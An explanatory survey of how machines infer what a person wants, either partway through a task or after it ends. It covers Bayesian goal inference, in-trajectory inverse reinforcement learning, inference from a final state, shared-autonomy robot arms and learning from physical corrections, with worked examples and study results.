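# Inferring what a person wants during a task or after its outcome is known

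## Two times at which an objective can be inferred

Objective inference means working out what a person wants from evidence they give, deliberately or not. Machines that act on someone's behalf, such as household robots and chatbots, need an objective, but designers have found it hard to write one down in advance as a formula that produces the right behaviour in every situation. Researchers therefore build systems that estimate the objective from what people do, say, correct and approve.

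A system can estimate what a person wants while the task is still running or after it ends. During the task, it can guess from the few steps it has seen and revise the guess as it sees more. If it waits until the task is over, it can use the full sequence of steps, or at least the result. For example, someone who takes four plates out of a cupboard may be laying the table or clearing the cupboard. A helper who waits until the task is over will know which, but it will be too late to help.

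### Reading behaviour, corrections, words and ratings

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats very different kinds of evidence about what a person wants as choices. In each case, the person picked one option from a set, more or less because it served what they want. To interpret the choice, a robot has to know what the other options were and what each would have meant for its own behaviour.

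The running example is a robot that must cross a floor with a rug on it. If the person demonstrates a path around the rug, the options were all the paths they could have demonstrated. If the person pushes the robot off its course, the options were all the possible pushes, and the robot interprets the actual push as a whole path, bent to pass through the new point. The words "avoid the rug" stand for every path that keeps off it. Switching the robot off is also a choice, because the person could have let it continue, so the robot should conclude that standing still is better than whatever it was about to do. People reward and punish relative to what they expected, so a bad rating is a comparison between the robot's path and the path the person had in mind.

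Jeon and colleagues assume that the person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β × reward), where β measures how reliably the person chooses what is best. At β = 0 the choice is random and carries no information. When β is large, the person almost always picks one of the best options, so a single choice rules out many objectives, though never all but one. For example, a comparison between two paths that both reach the goal gives information about the rug but not about the goal. The set of options is often a guess as well, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse objective than a designer could have written by hand.

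### Episodes, trajectories and rewards

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an agent learns by acting and collecting rewards. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025) describes the standard set-up, in which the agent observes its environment, takes an action and observes again. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions. A reward function scores each action in each situation, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward.

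An episode is one run of the task from start to finish. In *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), the learner chooses a policy, starts in some situation, and then for a fixed number of steps takes an action, receives a reward and moves to the next situation. The resulting sequence of situations and actions is the trajectory, and the part an observer has seen so far is a prefix.

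Reinforcement learning ordinarily starts from a reward function and searches for a policy, whereas objective inference starts from behaviour and works back to the reward function behind it. An observer who cannot see the person's objective can assign a probability to each candidate objective. These probabilities are called the prior before the observer takes any evidence into account, and the posterior afterwards.

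The form of the reward function affects when an objective can be inferred. If the function scores single actions, as in Murphy's account, an unfinished trajectory has a running total. Jeon and colleagues let it score whole trajectories, which covers wants that no single step satisfies, such as a balanced week of meals. But an unfinished trajectory can then be scored only by predicting how it will end.

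### Evidence, estimate and commitment

The assistant receives evidence about what a person wants, updates its estimate, and commits to an action. These three events can happen far apart in time, and a system may handle one well and another badly.

In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) used a simulated user with hidden preferences over eight attributes of films. The assistant asks the user to compare ten pairs of films they have seen, then recommends one of 40 they have not. It can update its belief about the user's tastes after each answer, but commits to a recommendation only at the end. Li and colleagues wrote a program that does this by explicitly calculating probabilities, and trained a small language model to imitate it. Models that copied only the program's questions and decisions gathered much of the information but failed to turn it into a good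 recommendation. A model that also learned to write down the program's current belief did far better. Its recommended film had an average rank of 0.10, on a scale where 0 is the user's favourite. The same model averaged 0.50 before training, about the same as a random pick.

An estimate can also change too readily. *MindZero* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested helpers that watch someone move through a grid and guess which two coloured blocks that person means to bring together. GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3-Flash, run without extended reasoning because the helper had to decide in real time, produced no speedup. Their guesses changed so often that the helper kept reversing direction and never picked up a block before the task ended. In a simulated household, however, the same two models produced speedups of 9.4% and 17.7%.

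The household experiments also measured the benefit of considering several possible goals instead of one. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model to list possible goals with a probability for each, and a helper built on it finished tasks 19.1% faster than the person alone. The speedup fell to 10.3% when the model named only its most likely goal, and to 5.2% when it kept the list but was trained without the component that discouraged overconfidence. A trial with 12 human participants gave a speedup of 19.7%, with a standard error of 6.3 points, so the advantage carries over to real people, though its size is uncertain.

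A commitment is an action that treats one reading of the objective as settled and can't be undone without some loss. The size of that loss varies. *Early and Revocable Time Series Classification* (2021) notes that all the earlier work on early decisions known to its authors treated the decision as irrevocable. Commitments in household help are easier to undo, since a helper who has fetched the wrong plates can put them back and lose only time. A commitment is premature if, given the odds at the moment of acting, waiting or asking had a higher expected value, so a commitment can turn out wrong without having been premature.

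### Inference in use and feedback in training

Everything described so far happens within one episode. The assistant's estimate of the objective changes while its policy, the rule that maps what it has seen to what it does, stays the same. Researchers call this online inference, though "mid-episode inference" is a plainer name. After-outcome inference begins only once the complete trajectory or its result is available.

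Training differs from inference within an episode because feedback on past episodes changes the model itself, and so changes its behaviour in every later episode, often for people other than those who gave the feedback. Timing matters here too, because a trainer can score each step (process supervision) or only the final result (outcome supervision). A late (high-latency) signal creates the problem of credit assignment, which is working out which earlier steps deserve the reward or blame. A wrong lesson learned in training carries over into many later conversations, whereas an assistant that guesses wrongly within an episode can correct itself at the next step.

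One system can contain both processes. During training, Zhang and colleagues rewarded their model for proposing goals under which the person's observed actions would have been likely, so nobody had to label the true goals. After training, the model updated its estimate of new people's goals as they moved. In an assistance game, a person and an assistant act for one shared reward that only the person knows at the start. Work on these games likewise trains a policy over many episodes so that it can infer an objective within a single episode.

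### Updating on a prefix

Bayes' rule states how an observer should revise the posterior as steps come in:

P(goal | steps so far) ∝ P(goal) × P(step 1 | goal) × … × P(step t | goal)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer computes the right-hand side for every candidate goal, then scales the results so that they sum to one. Each new step adds one more factor to the product, so the observer does not have to start over. Multiplying the factors assumes that the goal stays fixed and that each step depends only on the goal and the current situation.

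The factors P(step | goal) require a model of how people pursue goals. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, assumed that people tend to take efficient paths, with some noise, and tested whether human observers reason as if they assumed the same. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a maze with a wall and three marked goals, A, B and C. The animation stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. They rated A and B about equally while the dot was on a shortest path to both, but clearly favored one once it had moved one step past the wall. They also took into account paths the dot didn't take. If the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B and the dot went around the wall instead, they lowered their rating of B early.

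In a second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then rated which goal the dot had been pursuing at some earlier point. Their ratings were less confident than those made partway, even though they had seen more of the path. This may be partly because the instructions told them that scientists were unsure how the moving creatures chose where to go, and the task was probably harder too. But Baker and colleagues also found that participants allowed for a change of mind. A model with one fixed goal correlated at 0.82 with the ratings made partway and at only 0.57 with those made in retrospect. A model in which the goal could change reached 0.97 and 0.95. Although the end of a path is excellent evidence of the goal a person finished with, it is weaker evidence of what they wanted halfway.

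How much of a trajectory is needed to infer the goal depends on the task. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) measured the probability their algorithm assigned to the true goal at the first, second and third quarter of a trajectory. When an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, the averages were 0.47, 0.83 and 0.90. When an agent needed keys to reach one of three gems in a maze, they were 0.37, 0.51 and 0.61, compared with 0.33 for a blind guess. In one maze run, the algorithm rated the yellow gem most likely after the agent picked up a key, then switched to the blue gem, the true goal, when the agent turned back for another key. An assistant that set off for the yellow gem after the first key would have gone to the wrong gem, even though it was following the best guess available.

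Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm chooses from a short list of final goals, while the goals people pursue are open-ended. Most work of this kind has the same limit, so a posterior of 0.9 for one goal assumes that the person's actual goal is on the list. *Robots That Take Initiative* (2026) makes a similar criticism of goal inference in robotics, where existing systems take the possible goals, the link between actions and goals, and the person's policy as given instead of learning them.

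### What waiting costs

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a person is pursuing goal A or goal B, with equal prior probability, and will take ten steps. Each step points toward A with probability 0.7 if the goal is A and 0.4 if it is B, so each step toward A multiplies the odds in favour of A by 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. If every step points toward A, the odds after three steps are 1.75³, about 5.4 to 1, which is a probability of 0.84.

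The assistant may step in once. Helping with the right goal after step t saves 10 − t units of effort, and helping with the wrong one adds 12. If p is the probability that the goal is A, the expected value of helping with A is p × (10 − t) − (1 − p) × 12. The last column of the table replaces the 12 with 40.

| Steps seen, all toward A | Probability of A | Value of helping now, error costs 12 | Value of helping now, error costs 40 |
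|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −1.0 | −15.0 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 1.4 | −8.8 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 3.1 | −3.8 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 4.0 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 0.90 | **4.3** | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 3.5 | **2.5** |
| 7 | 0.98 | 2.7 | 2.2 |
| 8 | 0.99 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 9 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 10 (no help given) | above 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

With an error penalty of 12, the value peaks at step 4, when the assistant still has about a 10% chance of being wrong. Raising the penalty to 40 moves the peak to step 6 and lowers it. In both cases, waiting until the end has no value, however certain the assistant has become.

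A rule for when to act has to average over the steps the assistant has not yet seen. The table does not support a rule such as "act at step 4", because it follows one path on which every step happens to point to A, and an assistant at step 2 does not know that steps 3 and 4 will do so. Suppose that the error penalty is 12, that a step not toward A is a step toward B, and that the assistant may help with either goal or with neither. After two steps toward A, helping at once is worth 3.1. If the assistant waits, the third step points to A with probability 0.63, and the assistant's position is then worth 4.0. Otherwise the probability of A drops back to 0.60, and the best use of the remaining steps is worth about 0.9. Waiting is therefore worth 2.8 on average, so the assistant should act at step 2, well before the peak in the table. After one step, acting is worth 1.4 and waiting is worth 2.3,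 so the assistant should wait.

Statisticians call this an optimal stopping problem. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024), in *Early Classification of Time Series*, survey methods for a closely related problem, that of naming the class of a series of measurements, such as a patient's readings in an emergency room, before the series is complete. The goal is to answer when the penalty for a wrong answer plus the penalty for delay is smallest. Nobody can compute that moment exactly without the full series, so every practical method approximates it. Most are myopic, acting as soon as some measure of present confidence is high enough. Others look ahead, such as the rules that Achenchabe, Bondu and colleagues (2020) developed in *Early Classification of Time Series*, which weigh the information still to come against the penalty for waiting. This is the calculation made above for the third step.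 Renault and colleagues report that three simple baselines, one of them a plain confidence threshold, often did surprisingly well.

The oldest solution is Abraham Wald's sequential test, which adds up the evidence for two hypotheses and stops when the total crosses one of two thresholds. It gives optimal stopping times when the observations are independent under each hypothesis, as the steps in the example are, but human steps are rarely independent. A person who has started around a wall will usually keep going around it for several steps, whatever lies on the other side. An observer who counts each of those steps as fresh evidence at 0.7 against 0.4 will grow too confident and help too soon.

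## Learning a reward function from a trajectory that has not ended

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can infer a goal without a prewritten list of possible goals. It takes demonstrations of a task and searches for a reward function under which that behaviour would make sense, usually together with a policy that would reproduce it. Researchers call whoever performs the task the "expert" and the system that observes them the "learner". The reward function may be a weighted sum of a few features, such as speed and distance from a wall, or a neural network.

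Most versions of IRL need at least one complete trajectory before they can learn anything. Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace this to the widely used maximum-entropy version, which gives a whole trajectory τ the probability

P(τ) = exp(R_θ(τ)) / Z_θ

Here R_θ(τ) is the total reward of the trajectory τ under the parameters θ, and Z_θ is the sum of exp(R_θ) over every trajectory the expert could have taken. In a large environment the learner cannot compute this sum exactly, so it estimates the sum by running its own policy to the end many times. It then adjusts θ until the expert's trajectory scores well relative to the trajectories from its own policy. This calculation requires the expert's complete trajectory. Earlier "online" methods could learn from one demonstration at a time, but they still had to wait for each one to finish.

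*In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Zhu, 2024) introduces MERIT-IRL (meta-regularized in-trajectory IRL), a method that updates a reward function after every step of a single trajectory instead of waiting for the trajectory to end. One of the paper's examples is an adviser who wants to learn an investor's risk preference from daily trades before a competitor wins the customer. Another is a rescue team that must guess where a gunman in a building is heading.

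### One update per step

At step t the expert is in situation s_t and takes action a_t. The loss for that step is

L_t(θ) = γ^t × [ −log π_θ(a_t | s_t) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ̄‖² ]

The policy π_θ maximizes the reward under θ plus a bonus for randomness. The first term in the brackets is small when that policy makes the expert's action likely. The second term grows as θ moves away from θ̄, a starting point learned from related tasks, and λ sets that term's weight. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later steps count for less.

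Each new step of the expert triggers the same sequence:

1. The learner improves its policy by one step under the current reward function.
2. It runs this policy onward from the expert's latest situation and action, and joins the result to the steps it has observed. The joined trajectory has a real beginning and a guessed ending.
3. It runs the policy again from the expert's starting point, which produces a second complete trajectory that is entirely its own.
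4. It takes one gradient step on θ, which raises the reward of the joined trajectory relative to the learner's own and pulls θ back toward θ̄.

In symbols, with R_θ now the discounted total reward and α_t the step size, the last item is

θ_{t+1} = θ_t − α_t [ ∇R_θ(own) − ∇R_θ(joined) + λ_t (θ_t − θ̄) ]

where λ_t is the sum of λγ^i over the steps seen so far. Liu and Zhu allow only one step of each kind because the expert's next move may arrive before the learner could solve either problem fully. As the trajectory grows, real steps replace guessed ones, and the update approaches that of standard IRL.

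### Why comparing prefixes fails

A simpler method would compare the first t steps of the expert's path with those of the learner's. Suppose a woman wants to reach a shop across a river and walks along the bank toward a bridge. Halfway there, the only places that distinguish her path from the learner's are on the bank, so the simpler method infers that she likes the bank, because it treats the present moment as the end of the walk. If the learner also adds the places she could go next, the comparison includes the bridge and the far side, and some of the reward can be assigned to them.

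The mathematics points the same way. Under the policy π_θ, the log-probability of an action equals Q(s, a) − V(s). Q is the value of taking action a in situation s and continuing to the end, and V is the value of being in s before choosing. When each action has a predictable effect, adding these differences over the observed steps cancels most of the terms:

Σ γ^i log π_θ(a_i | s_i) = Σ γ^i r_θ(s_i, a_i) + γ^{t+1} V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_0)

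Both sums run from step 0 to step t. The term V(s_{t+1}) is the value of everything that could still follow from the expert's current state. Comparing prefixes drops this term and cuts V(s_0) off after t steps, so the gradient is biased even if the learner's policy is exactly right for its current reward function. The guessed ending provides an estimate of V(s_{t+1}).

### What the regret bounds guarantee

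Regret is the total loss of the learner's successive estimates minus the total loss of the best single θ, chosen after seeing all T steps. Liu and Zhu prove that if the reward function is linear in θ, the expected regret is at most c₁ + c₂(log T + 1) for some constants c₁ and c₂. Since log T grows more slowly than T, the expected regret per step shrinks toward zero.

With a neural network, the loss can have many local minima, so they bound a weaker quantity, the local regret, which is the squared slope of the average loss so far, summed over all T steps. It grows no faster than √T + log T + √T log T, so the learner approaches a point where the loss is flat, though not necessarily its lowest point.

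Both results assume that the reward and its gradient change at a limited rate as θ changes. They also assume that, under any policy, the distribution of situations the expert meets converges geometrically fast. The proofs need the second assumption because each step of a trajectory depends on the one before, whereas earlier proofs relied on independent data. The log T result also assumes that the expert's true reward function is linear.

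These guarantees are weaker than they look because the factor γ^t shrinks later losses geometrically. If the part in brackets never exceeds some size B, the losses of an endless trajectory add up to at most B/(1 − γ), so even a learner that never improved would have bounded regret. The loss also measures how well the learner predicts actions, and Liu and Zhu leave open whether the learner recovers the expert's actual reward function or another that fits the same behaviour. The experiments are better evidence that the method works.

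### How early the learner matched the expert

Three of the experiments use simulated robots whose task is to hold a target speed. At each step, a robot loses points equal to the difference between its speed and the target, so scores are negative and the best are closest to zero. Liu and Zhu learned θ̄ from 50 related tasks and tested on 10 new ones, each with a single expert trajectory of 1,000 steps. In a fourth experiment, where higher scores are also better, simulated investors with different tolerances for risk traded 30 real stocks at 2021 prices over 252 days.

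The table gives average scores after the learner had seen the whole trajectory. The "complete trajectory" baseline, which Liu and Zhu call Hindsight, runs standard IRL on the finished demonstration and uses the same learned prior.

| Task | MERIT-IRL | Without the prior | Prefix-only update | Prefix-only, no prior | Complete trajectory | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | −214.6 | −386.8 | −548.2 | −765.3 | −208.7 | −181.5 |
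| Walker | −654.8 | −891.8 | −962.4 | −1349.3 | −648.2 | −634.2 |
| Hopper | −476.7 | −669.9 | −691.0 | −1112.1 | −455.7 | −421.7 |
| Stock trading | 386.7 | 256.8 | 192.5 | 72.3 | 390.3 | 403.2 |

Learning step by step performed almost as well as waiting for the full trajectory. On HalfCheetah the gap was about 6 points, while MERIT-IRL's scores had a standard deviation of 54 across the ten tasks. MERIT-IRL also saved a lot of time, performing about as well as the expert after 40% of the trajectory on HalfCheetah, 50% on Hopper, 60% on Walker and 56% in stock trading. Without the learned prior, the HalfCheetah learner needed over 90% of the trajectory to come close to the expert, and its final shortfall was still about twice the expert's.

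In the navigation experiment, a simulated gunman walked 140 steps from a door to a target in the opposite corner, and Liu and Zhu drew the reward learned at each stage as a heat map of the floor. At step 40 the map did not reveal the destination, so a rescue team acting then would have had to guess. By step 60 the map nearly revealed it, and by step 80 the map was precise and the learned policy reached the target every time. A rescue team would then have had 60 steps left to act.

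The guessed ending affects the final scores more than the prior does. On HalfCheetah, removing the prior lowered the score by 172 points and switching to the prefix-only update lowered it by 334. The prefix-only update also caused the larger drop on the other three tasks. But the prior gives the learner a better start, which largely explains why 40% of the trajectory was enough. Learning the prior took complete trajectories from 50 other tasks, so some of the waiting happens before the new task starts.

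The test tasks also suited the prior. Their target speeds lay between 1.5 and 2.0, inside the range of 0 to 3 that Liu and Zhu used to learn the prior. A learner that always assumed 1.5, the middle of that range, would have been off by only 0.25 on average. The stock-trading tests had the same design, with risk thresholds of 45 to 50 inside a range of 30 to 60. None of these experiments shows how quickly the learner would recover if the prior were misleading, as it might be for a person with unusual preferences.

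### Goals behind plans that go wrong

MERIT-IRL assumes an expert who acts nearly optimally, apart from some randomness in individual actions. But people also plan badly. They set off without a key they will need, turn back, or get stuck. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues designed Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the algorithm they tested on mazes and lettered blocks, to account for such mistakes. It models a person who searches for a plan for a limited time, follows the most promising partial plan, and searches again when that plan runs out.

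The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan for reaching it. After every move, it gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the move, and it extends a plan only when the person has moved past its end. This saves a lot of computation. In the gem maze, SIPS averaged 0.86 seconds per step, compared with 154 seconds for a conventional Bayesian form of IRL.

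In one maze, the agent uses up its first key on a door near the blue gem, without realising that it needs to collect two other keys, and never gets the gem. SIPS infers that the agent wants the blue gem when the agent unlocks that door. An observer who saw only that the agent collected no gem might conclude that it had not wanted one.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to judge the goal in ten trajectories, six of them flawed or failed. Their answers correlated at 0.89 with those of SIPS and at 0.51 with those of Bayesian IRL, even though the researchers had given Bayesian IRL the full trajectories in advance to help it compute its policies. Bayesian IRL treats a reversal as random noise, so it kept favouring the wrong gem after the agent had turned back. MERIT-IRL also assumes similar noise in single actions, and Liu and Zhu did not test it on an expert who backtracks.

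SIPS also gives a probability for each goal, whereas MERIT-IRL gives one best estimate of θ with no measure of confidence. But SIPS must be given the rules of the environment as well as its list of goals.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) tested goal inference without giving observers a list of possible goals. The 100 participants watched someone stack lettered blocks, knowing only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. Between 145 and 807 words were possible, depending on the blocks. The paper's extended algorithm proposes words that would complete what is already stacked, then discards those that would make the observed moves wasteful. For example, I on top of N and K suggests "pink", but if the next move puts T on top of P, "pink" becomes unlikely. The algorithm matched human guesses somewhat better than an exact calculation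 over every word. When the opening moves were misleading, both the participants and the algorithm held on to wrong guesses such as "atom" and "custom". An observer who considers only a few goals can start guessing early, but may be slow to abandon a bad guess.

### Inference from a final state alone

At the other extreme, the learner sees no steps at all. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, imagine a robot that enters a room where a woman called Alice has been acting for some time. The robot sees only how she left things. For each candidate reward function, it considers every past that could have led to this state and adds up their probabilities:

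P(final state | θ) = Σ P(trajectory | θ), over all trajectories that end in that state

It then chooses the θ that makes the final state most likely, taking a prior into account. In one small grid world, there is an unbroken vase in the middle of the room. If Alice had not cared about the vase, she would probably have walked through it, so the robot infers that she wants it intact and goes around it while doing its own task. In another, a robot with no instructions sees two apples in a basket beside some trees and starts picking apples.

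A trajectory could settle some questions that the final state leaves open. When one battery is missing and a toy train is running, Alice may want the train to run or may simply want fewer batteries, and the robot can hardly tell which. It also learns nothing about her preferences from an intact vase far from any route she would have taken, because the vase would have survived whether she cared about it or not. Shah and colleagues found that their robot broke this vase when it knew where Alice had started, but spared it when it did not know, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

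The inference also depends on how long Alice had been there. Two apples after a few steps suggest that she wants apples, but two after 100 steps suggest that she hardly cares. The method requires knowledge of how the environment works and which features might matter, and Shah and colleagues tested it only in toy worlds. The late timing does little harm in these examples, because Alice will still want her vases intact after she has finished her errand.

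### An observer that only watches

In all these methods, the observer only watches, and the person acts as if alone. If an assistant opens a door because of an early guess, the person may walk through because the door is open, and a model of someone acting alone will treat that step as independent evidence for the guess. An agent that acts while inferring what someone wants therefore needs a model of how that person responds to it.

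Later work has relaxed some of these limits. Ghanem and colleagues update a neural reward function after each expert sample, starting from random parameters, so they need no prior from related tasks. They replace log Z_θ with an upper bound that is a sum with one term per sample, and adapt the size of each update to the curvature of the loss. On a simulated cart that balances a pole, the method matched the expert within one episode. On HalfCheetah, it averaged 50% of the expert's reward across all training episodes, while the five other methods tested all scored below zero. But the learner replays the same expert trajectory over many episodes, so most of these results do not show what it could infer the first time through.

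Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Interaction Scenarios via Bi-level Optimization*, let the learner act and the expert respond. The two may have different objectives, like a car and a pedestrian at a crossing. The learner interacts with the expert, fits a reward function to the expert's behaviour, adjusts its own behaviour, then repeats. In a simulation of a robot moving around a person, this method scored −21.1, close to the −20.2 of a method given both true reward functions. A conventional inverse reinforcement learning method that did not model how each side affects the other scored −101.5. However, the learner collects a batch of complete interactions before each revision of its estimate, so it cannot revise the estimate partway through an interaction.

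## Robots that are guided and corrected while they move

When a person steers a robot arm with a joystick, the arm can add movements of its own, which roboticists call shared control or shared autonomy. The person then reacts to those movements as well as to the task. Steering without help is slow because an arm can usually move in more ways than a joystick can command at once. If the robot could identify the object the person wanted, it could make most of the movements itself, but it has to infer this from how the person moves the joystick while the arm is already moving.

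### Blending in help for the likeliest goal

Dragan and Srinivasa (2013), in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control*, treat help as a weighted average of two commands:

robot's movement = (1 − α) × U + α × P

U is the movement the person commands, and P is the movement the robot would make toward the goal it considers most likely. The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the robot does. It depends on the robot's confidence. In the experiments, this confidence was max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted object and D is the distance beyond which the robot gives no help.

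*Teleoperation with Intelligent and Customizable Interfaces* (Dragan, Srinivasa and Lee, 2013) compares two ways to set α. In the timid version, α rose with confidence but levelled off before the robot had full control. In the aggressive version, the robot took over as soon as its confidence passed a threshold. Eight students steered a robot by moving their own arms, and always had to grasp the farther of two objects. In half the tasks, the researchers told the robot which object was the target. In the other half, the robot headed for the nearer object until the student's arm was closer to the target.

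Aggressive help took 19.4 seconds longer overall, on tasks that averaged about 28 seconds. But the robot started with the wrong goal in half the tasks, and Dragan and colleagues estimated that aggressive help would be faster if the robot were wrong in fewer than 16% of cases. This break-even point implies that a wrong takeover added about five times as much time as a right one saved.

Students mostly preferred the version that was faster. On hard tasks, they preferred aggressive help when the robot guessed correctly and timid help when it guessed wrong. On easy tasks with a correct guess, they split evenly, and some chose the timid version even though it was slightly slower, because they felt more in control. In a shorter account of the same study, *Assistive Teleoperation for Manipulation Tasks* (2012), Dragan and Srinivasa add that participants stopped trusting the aggressive version once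 they saw it make a mistake. They could not tell from the robot's motion whether its guess was right.

People can also make their goals easier to infer. Dragan and colleagues showed four novices what the robot was predicting and trained them to exaggerate their movements to the left or right. A score for how clearly the movements revealed the goal, on a scale from −1 to 1, rose from 0.19 to 0.27. For four other novices, who used a simulated robot whose joints matched a human body, the score rose from 0.21 to 0.42. The first group's small gain was therefore probably due to the awkward mapping from their bodies to the robot's.

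### Helping with every possible goal at once

A robot does not have to choose a goal before it helps. Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, choose the movement a that minimizes the expected cost over all the goals:

Q(b, a, u) = Σ b(g) × Q_g(x, a, u)

Here b(g) is the posterior probability of goal g, x is the arm's current state and u is the person's command. Q_g is the cost of making movement a now and then finishing the task if the goal is g, so a lower Q is better. The cost includes a penalty for departing from the person's command. The "hindsight" in the title means that the robot evaluates each movement as if it would learn the true goal immediately afterwards. This shortcut makes the calculation fast enough to run while the arm moves, but it also means the robot never makes a movement just to find out what the person wants.

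Suppose a cup and a canteen stand 30 cm ahead of the hand, the cup 10 cm to the left and the canteen 10 cm to the right. The robot gives each object a probability of 0.5 of being the one the person wants, and it tries to minimize the expected remaining distance. Moving 1 cm straight ahead brings the hand about 0.95 cm closer to both objects. Moving 1 cm directly toward the cup brings it 1 cm closer to the cup but only 0.8 cm closer to the canteen, an average of 0.9 cm. The robot should therefore move straight ahead, and it can do so at once, even though both objects are equally likely. A robot that blends by distance would give no help until the hand was close to one of them.

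If the hand is directly between the two objects, each centimetre toward the cup is a centimetre away from the canteen, so the expected saving in distance per centimetre equals the difference between the two probabilities. The saving is zero when each probability is 0.5, and 0.6 cm when the cup has a probability of 0.8. In this position, the help grows with confidence, as it does in blending.

The robot must also avoid treating its own movements as evidence. If it moves toward the canteen because the canteen seems likely, its hand gets closer to the canteen, and a method that uses only the hand's position will then assign the canteen a higher probability. Javdani and colleagues prevent this by updating the posterior from the joystick inputs alone, but they still assume that people steer as they would without help. In *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, Aronson and Short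 (2024) found that people can overcome the assistance and reach their goal, but have to correct for how it changes the robot's movement. Some joystick inputs are therefore reactions to the robot and not evidence about the goal.

Ten people with robotics experience tried both methods, using two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the expected-cost method (p = 0.006) and gave less input (p = 0.021). Part of this advantage may come from getting help earlier, because the blending method gave none at the starting position.

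Participants nevertheless leaned toward blending. Their average preference was 2.90 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for the expected-cost method. When asked whether they would like to use each system, they gave blending 4.90 out of 7 and the expected-cost method 4.10. Neither difference was statistically significant with so few people, but Javdani and colleagues had expected the opposite, because earlier studies had linked faster work with greater satisfaction. The participants knew they had been faster with the expected-cost method, but one complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own.

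Some participants who liked the expected-cost method had changed how they steered, letting the robot do most of the moving and giving only enough input to pick out the right object. One never gave input along one axis, because the robot always moved along that axis toward all three objects. Participants who preferred blending often steered against the robot's movements. Javdani and colleagues suggest learning a separate cost function for each person. Someone who values control highly would then get less help at the start, even when a movement serves every goal.

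### Learning from a push

A robot that knows where to take a cup may still carry it in a way the person dislikes, for example too high above the table. A person standing next to the robot can push the arm down. Conventional controllers treat the push as a disturbance, so the arm gives way and then returns to its planned path. In *Learning Robot Objectives from Physical Human Interaction* (2017), Bajcsy, Losey and colleagues instead treat the push as evidence that the robot has the wrong objective.

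Their robot scores a path ξ by adding up features such as speed and distance to the table, each multiplied by a weight. The totals are Φ(ξ), the weights are θ, and the score is θ · Φ(ξ). As in the rug example, the robot interprets a push as a bent version, ξ_H, of its planned path ξ_R, with both ends kept fixed. It then updates the weights:

θ_new = θ + η [Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R)]

The number η sets the size of the change. If the bent path stays farther from the person than the planned one, the weight on distance from the person goes up. The robot then replans the rest of the movement with the new weights. Like the guessed ending in MERIT-IRL, the bent path lets the robot learn from an episode that is still running. It also lets one push affect the path beyond the spot where it happened. In one of the paper's illustrations, a person pushes the robot away from an obstacle, and the new path keeps farther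 from the next obstacle too.

Ten participants corrected a robot arm that carried a cup for 15 seconds. In different tasks, the arm tilted the cup, held it too high or moved it over a laptop. Participants pushed with less force and for less time when the robot learned from their corrections than when it gave way and then returned to its original path. The learning robot's paths were also closer to the desired one (p < 0.0001 for all three differences). On 7-point scales, participants rated its understanding of what they wanted at 5.10, against 1.70 for the other robot, and its collaboration at 4.80, against 1.80. They did not find its responses easier to anticipate, rating them 4.70, against 4.90 for the other robot.

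The comparison robot could not learn, so a large difference was likely. The researchers also chose the desired path and showed it to the participants beforehand. The learning robot had only two features to consider, its speed and the feature that was wrong, so a push was unlikely to teach it the wrong thing.

### Pushes with more than one explanation

Suppose the robot's features are the cup's total height above the table and its total tilt, with both weights at zero. A person pushes the arm down, and the wrist turns a little as it moves. The bent path has 4 units less height and 2 units more tilt than the original. With η = 0.1, the update lowers the weight on height by 0.4, as the person intended, but it also raises the weight on tilt by 0.2, so the robot now favors paths that tilt the cup.

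Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, reduce this error by assuming that each push is about one feature. For each feature i, the robot considers how its best path would change if only the weight on i changed. If J_i is the resulting change in the feature totals, the robot picks the feature that best matches the push:

i* = the i that maximizes |J_i · (Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R))|

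Calculating J_i takes too long during a movement, so they assume that changing a weight mainly affects its own feature. The robot then updates only the weight on the feature that changed most. In the example this is height, so the weight on tilt stays at zero. The person can still change another feature with a later push. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) reports that this rule reduced unintended learning in earlier tests. The rule fails when the accidental change is larger than the intended one. If the push had added 5 units of tilt, the robot would have learned only about tilt.

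Both updates also treat each push as independent evidence, although a person may use several pushes to make a single correction. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) instead infers the person's objective from the sequence of pushes.

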